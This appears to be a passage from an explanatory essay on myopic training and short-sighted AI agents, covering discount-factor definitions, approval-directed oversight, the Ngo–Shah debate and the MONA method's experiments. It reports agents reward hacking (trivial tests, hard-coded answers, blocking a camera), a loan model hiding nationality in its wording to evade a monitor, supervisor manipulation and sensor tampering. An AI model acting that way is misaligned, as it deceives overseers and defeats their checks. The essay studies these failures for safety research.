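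Ordinary training has a similar problem. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent learns action values, its estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. It therefore can't settle on taking one box. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the agent may never settle on one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, so an agent that almost always picks its current favourite can't settle. Agents that choose with probabilities based on their estimates often settle if they reduce their randomness slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which these agents also fail to settle.

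An environment can respond to more than the agent's action probabilities. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if so and −1 if not. Two agents with the same history can take the same action and get opposite rewards, so no table of state-action values could describe what the action is worth.

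### How an evaluator's reasoning decides the agent's choice

If values depend on how the environment predicts the agent, someone has to decide how to calculate them. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks who makes that decision when an overseer scores an agent's action by its expected utility.

The two main candidates for the calculation are evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional expectation, which treats the action as evidence about everything correlated with it, while causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and utility is measured in dollars, the evidential calculation values taking one box at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. On the causal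 calculation, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one, however likely the million is to be there, because the choice can't affect whether it is.

The overseer and the agent may use different theories. Oesterheld shows that what the overseer looks at determines which theory prevails:

- If the overseer bases the score only on the action, the overseer's theory prevails. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, and an agent of either kind takes one box. With a causal overseer, both kinds of agent take both boxes.
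- If the overseer waits and scores the money the agent actually receives, the agent's theory prevails. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever theory the overseer holds.

The two theories imply that the same action scores higher when the score depends only on the action, because the agent's choice then causes its score directly. But if the score depends on the money, the agent has to estimate how its choice relates to the contents of the box, and the theories differ on how to do this.

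Both theories agree that, once the agent has acted, the conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of how much money it has made. But if a causal overseer uses that estimate to score the action, the agent will take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. The overseer therefore has to either give less accurate scores or encourage the agent to take one box.

A score based only on the action works like a reward with the future folded into it, so a designer who sets such a reward also supplies the decision theory. In ordinary MDPs, giving a reward of Q*(s, a) immediately is equivalent to giving r + γV*(s′) one step later. This equivalence fails in a Newcomb-like problem, where agents with different decision theories disagree about the expected value of the later reward, so the delay can change what the agent does.

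If designers want the overseer to settle such questions, Oesterheld recommends having it assign scores before it observes any results. The scores will be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and its results, the designer must ensure that the overseer and the agent use the same theory. The proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and they assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. That decision can be a choice of policy, but Oesterheld leaves open whether the proofs extend to a sequence of separately scored actions.

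## Whether a zero discount still marks out a short-sighted agent

The earlier constructions support a short argument that a discount factor of zero cannot define a short-sighted agent:

1. An agent is myopic if its policy is optimal for some reward at a discount factor of 0.
2. Any policy that is optimal at a higher discount factor is also optimal for some reward at a discount factor of 0.
3. Therefore every far-sighted agent that acts optimally is myopic, and the definition excludes none of them.

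The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to change one of them.

### Testing the premises

Using Q* as the reward proves that, in finite MDPs with a discount factor below 1, a far-sighted policy can be optimal for an agent that maximises only the next reward. The indicator reward extends this result to every deterministic policy, including policies that serve nobody's long-run interests.

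The problem is in the definition, which allows any reward. A definition of far-sighted agents that also allowed any reward would be just as uninformative, as the indicator reward has already shown.

A stricter reading applies the discount factor to the agent's actual objective, which seems to be the intended meaning in the essay that Hubinger co-wrote. Under this reading, an agent that maximises the original rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 is not myopic, while an agent that maximises Q* with a discount factor of 0 is. Both agents still advance from A and collect in B, so one cannot predict their behaviour from the label.

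In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a more general definition, in which each decision assigns a weight to each reward. With ordinary discounting, an agent's successive decisions agree on how much later rewards matter relative to one another. Demski calls an objective myopic if the decisions disagree. An agent with a discount factor of 0 is the extreme case. In A it gives no weight to the reward it could get in B, and in B it cares about nothing else. The definition describes the conflict between an agent's successive decisions well, but it doesn't prevent folding, because a designer who replaces the original rewards with Q* leaves all the weights unchanged.

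### Restricting the reward

The most direct repair is to specify the reward before asking about the discount factor. Under the original rewards in the two-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 takes the reward of 1 in state A, so an agent that advances from A isn't myopic relative to those rewards. Its behaviour in state B is less informative, because collecting is best there at every discount factor.

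It is hard to decide which reward the definition should hold fixed. If the definition fixes the reward that expresses what the designer ultimately wants, an agent that learned to advance using a supervisor's step-by-step scores doesn't count as myopic, even though its training was myopic. If it fixes the feedback the agent received in training, that feedback can be a table of Q* values, and an agent that behaves far-sightedly again counts as myopic.

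Bowling and colleagues suggest a way to choose. They object to defining goals purely by behaviour, as Abel and colleagues do when they treat a task as an order over policies. They start from John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a goal is just a policy, the only computation left is to carry out that policy or express it in another form. They instead define a goal as a preference over possible histories, specified before any description of how the environment works, so the agent has to work out which behaviour achieves it. The indicator reward is an extreme case of defining a goal by behaviour. Q* isn't a goal in their sense either, because calculating it requires the transition probabilities.

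This suggests judging an agent by its behaviour in several environments. If someone blocks the way from A to B, as in the earlier example, a far-sighted agent with the original rewards switches from advancing to taking the reward of 1. No fixed table of scores makes both choices uniquely optimal at a discount factor of 0, because the table ranks the three actions in A the same way whether or not the way is blocked. If a myopic agent must maximise the same table in every environment, the definition does exclude far-sighted agents.

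But a far-sighted agent can adapt only if it can tell whether the way is open, and a designer can treat that information as part of the state. A then has two versions, and the table can give advancing 3.6 in the open one and 0.9 in the blocked one, so the triviality argument works again. To prevent this, the definition would have to forbid scores that depend on information about where actions lead, which is hard to do without also forbidding legitimate immediate rewards. For example, touching a stove hurts only if the stove is on, so the immediate reward depends on an observation that also helps to predict the future.

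Another proposal is to exclude Q* by allowing only simple rewards. Limiting only the length of a reward's description would not reliably do this, because the description of Q* is never much longer than that of the original problem. A short program can store the original rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and then apply the Bellman equation until the values settle, but it can take much longer to run. In chess, a reward for checkmate is short to state and quick to check, but calculating the optimal value of every position would take impractically long, and storing the values would take an enormous table. A limit on both description length and running time would therefore exclude Q* in chess.

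Requiring rewards to be simple would not exclude all those that produce far-sighted behaviour. An indicator reward, which is 1 when the agent takes the best policy's action and 0 otherwise, is simple whenever that policy is simple. In a corridor with a goal at the right-hand end, for example, it is 1 for each step to the right, and an agent with a discount factor of 0 walks straight to the goal.

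### Objectives that ignore consequences

Hubinger wanted myopia to prevent deception, but in 2019 he argued that caring only about the next reward is not enough, because it also matters what the agent's objective is about. An agent that cares about the state of the world can easily become a full long-term planner. One that cares about its own experiences might gather resources to run simulations of itself having them. He wanted an agent that cares only about its own output and disregards what the output causes. Another participant added that "output" has to mean the result that the agent's program defines mathematically, because an objective about the contents of certain memory cells would be about the world.

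Demski worried that the distinction would disappear, because someone can turn any goal about the world into an equivalent objective over outputs by scoring each output with its expected value under that goal. This is the general form of the Q* substitution. Demski assumed that Hubinger meant sufficiently simple objectives. Hubinger had considered adding the word "simple" but didn't think simplicity was the right measure. He replied that the function from outputs to scores should not go through the consequences of those outputs.

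The reply makes sense only as a condition on how the agent arrives at its ranking of outputs. It can't literally describe a property of a function. The Q* column of the two-state example is a list of five numbers, which would be the same whether someone obtained them by tracing consequences or at random.

We can make this precise by changing the agent's beliefs about where its outputs lead and checking whether its ranking of them changes. The first section described two agents with identical objectives and behaviour, one that has memorised the Q* column and one that simulates each action and calculates its value. Suppose both come to believe that B is empty. The planning agent now values advancing at 0 and takes the 1. The other still finds 3.6 in its table and advances. Only the planning agent's ranking depends on what it believes its actions will lead to, so this test can tell the two agents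 apart, which no test of their ordinary behaviour could do.

The test requires access to the agent's beliefs. An agent that carries out a far-sighted policy from memory passes it, because passing only means that the agent doesn't trace consequences itself, and its actions may still have a long-range purpose.

Hubinger preferred imitation as the target. In his example, an agent tries to match the output of HCH, an idealised system in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same system. The agent's score is the distance between its output and HCH's. HCH may think hard about the future when it chooses its answer, but nobody evaluates what the agent's output would cause. In the two-state example, the corresponding score is the indicator reward. If the demonstrator advances, every other action is equally wrong, however much harm it does.

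Applying the test to an imitator requires changing its beliefs about the world while keeping its beliefs about the demonstrator the same. An agent that only wants to match HCH will then still give the same answer, while an agent that shares HCH's goals may not. However, the two can be indistinguishable in training, because planning the way a planner does often helps to predict what it would do. A participant in a 2020 debate about myopic training made this point and asked what in such training would select the imitator over an agent with its own goals.

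### The debate about myopic training

If myopia is defined by the training process, anyone with the training code can test for it without looking inside the agent, by checking whether later rewards strengthen earlier actions. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit.

Myopic training makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge each action before seeing its results. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo could use a simple reward for winning. Scoring each move would have required them to understand its advantages in advance, which Ngo thought would have delayed the project by years or decades. Similarly, when an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the supervisor can give it 0, wait for the response and reward that, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic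 training, the supervisor has to decide immediately whether the email was good.

Ngo argued that a short-sighted agent rewarded with Q* has the same reasons to plan as a far-sighted agent rewarded with r. If planning helps an agent reach high rewards under r, it also helps an agent find the action with the highest Q*. The reverse formula extends this argument to any set of approval scores, since each set has an equivalent reward for a far-sighted agent.

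Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, accepted most of this. He agreed that approval is harder to give than a correct reward, that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, and that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking. But he argued that when feedback is imperfect, small errors in a reward can make catastrophe optimal, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards encourage a far-sighted agent to acquire resources or avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Approval encourages such steps only if the supervisor approves of them. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles to collect points, which a person scoring each action would not have approved of.

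The equivalence between approval and reward means that some reward matches each approval function, but typical mistakes in the two could still have different effects. Other participants noted that every policy, including a random one, is optimal for some reward, and that most policies don't seek power.

In the two-state example, if the designer overrates idling by more than 0.36, the agent idles forever, both with the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 and with Q* as the reward and a discount factor of 0. The two setups differ when the error is in a later state that the agent can steer towards. Small approval errors can still make the agent lose all the reward it could have earned. Shah claims only that the resulting failures are more likely to be useless than dangerous.

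No theorem supports that claim, and there is reason to doubt it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how sufficiently strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation. Approval is also an imperfect measure, and an agent can exploit it within a single step.

### Whether approval escapes the problem

Ngo replied that approval has to track consequences to be useful. A supervisor who approves of actions that should lead to more berries will approve of gaining power if that leads to more berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo countered that a supervisor who could notice the attempt could also penalise it with an ordinary reward.

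They traced the disagreement to whether people can judge actions without estimating their results. Shah thought they could, because people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they decide this by predicting outcomes. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for instance because the overseer had AI assistance. If the agent were more capable than its overseer, he expected myopic training to have little or no advantage.

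In Ngo's main example of manipulation, an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction and is swayed by it. The supervisor then gives the paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the supervisor.

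Ngo argued that if the supervisor predicted only that propaganda would appear, and not its wording, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. Predictions too vague to reproduce the propaganda would also be too vague for the supervisor to reward other plans that depend on details. For example, a supervisor who can't foresee which bolts a rocket will need can't approve of making them months in advance.

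This is a serious objection to the hope of making an agent safe without making it less capable. It is weaker if the designer will accept a less capable agent, because the designer can then use an overseer with limited foresight and give up the plans that the overseer can't follow.

### When the agent can influence its feedback

Ngo conceded that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own feedback. Suppose the agent in B can also tamper with a sensor. Tampering scores 0 and leads to a state where the broken sensor gives 100 before the episode ends.

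| Action in B | Score | Value at 0 | Value at 0.9 | Reward from the reverse formula | Value of that reward at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| tamper | 0 | 0 | 90 | −90 | 0 |

With the same scores, the short-sighted agent collects and the far-sighted agent tampers. The reverse formula can make the far-sighted agent collect too, but only by imposing an advance penalty of 90 for tampering. To set that penalty, the designer would need to know that the broken sensor will give 100, and a designer who knew that would probably fix the sensor.

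Ngo doubted that this mattered in practice. He argued that an agent would be unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code, and that an agent that did so on purpose would already have dangerous intentions. Influencing feedback has since turned out to be easier than this argument suggests. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modern agents often cheat by hard-coding answers to automated tests or exploiting the tests, and they reason explicitly about fooling the grader. These agents attack the tests rather than the training code, but the feedback often comes from those tests.

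### How MONA works

*MONA*, which a team at Google DeepMind released in January 2025, presents a training method based on Shah's side of the debate. The agent maximises the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, with a discount factor of 0. The approval must not depend on observing what the action leads to.

If approval equals the expected optimal value of the next state, the sum is Q* and the agent learns an optimal policy. The team proves this as an existence result. They also prove that if approval comes from the value function of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the two-state example, an expert might take the 1 in A but would collect the 4 in B. Approval based on this expert's values makes advancing worth 3.6, so the agent advances and beats the expert by 2.6.

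Another theorem uses a diagram of which variables affect which others to identify an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action through that variable to its objective. An ordinary agent has such an incentive for every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only for the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still gains from misleading the overseer about its present action, but not from preparing a later deception.

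### What the experiments found

The main experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA exactly the same feedback. The only difference was whether later rewards strengthened earlier actions.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.1, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is 1.1, compared with 0.7 for thorough tests. MONA uses only the 0.1 score to train the test-writing step, so it does not favour trivial tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved higher measured rewards, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

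In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

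MONA reached about 0.4. The agent given ordinary training went well beyond that, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. This ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in its wording. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

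The monitor may not have caused the hiding. The team later found that they had accidentally run a version that rewarded mentions of nationality, and the result was almost the same. They suspect the model's earlier safety training had already made it less likely to mention nationality openly.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. With approval from a policy that behaves as intended, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well.

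These results partly answer the triviality argument, in which the reward is changed to suit the discount factor while the behaviour stays fixed. In training, the feedback comes from a particular person, model or test suite, and nobody adjusts its unknown errors when the horizon changes. When the feedback is fixed, the discount factor affects what the agent learns.

The evidence comes from small tasks that the researchers designed to make multi-step cheating possible. Both language-model tasks have only two steps. In the programming task, the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

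### Approval that depends on outcomes

A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee the benefit of short-sightedness. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the researchers used the result as approval. The agent again optimised one step at a time, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen copy.

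The team describes a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| predicts how the overseer would finish the task | very safe, but limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | still rewards only what the overseer can see is useful |
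| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | may reward a trick that the predictor notices and the overseer does not |
| finishes the task in a simulator | the agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | close to ordinary training, except for what the simulator leaves out |
| lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the rewards | the same as ordinary training |

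The discount factor is 0 in every row. In the last row, the approval for an action is the return that followed it, so even ordinary training fits the description "reinforce each action only by its own feedback". A definition based on the training process must therefore restrict what the feedback may depend on, just as a definition based on the objective must restrict the reward.

In the 2020 debate, Shah suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole trajectory before approving its individual actions. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and warned that it would reinforce every step of a successful manipulation. MONA rules out this kind of approval, which also settles the point in Ngo's favour.

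### Limits and later work

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designers had to remove the incentive for this separately, by penalising long code. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step.

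Multi-step cheating is also still possible, because each step of a harmful plan might happen to look good to the overseer, or an agent with its own goals might take an action that commits its later selves to a plan. Lengthening the horizon doesn't have a steady effect either. In one problem constructed to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

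The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo's move 37, which experts first took for a blunder, would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. The team therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could detect and correct those systems' cheating. The frequent cheating that MIRI describes strengthens the case for such methods, although hard-coding answers is often a single-step form of cheating, which MONA doesn't prevent.

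*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. In the original team's released data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a score equal to the difference between two classifiers' estimates, one of the probability of intended behaviour and one of the probability of cheating.

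The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or one that exploits the classifiers.
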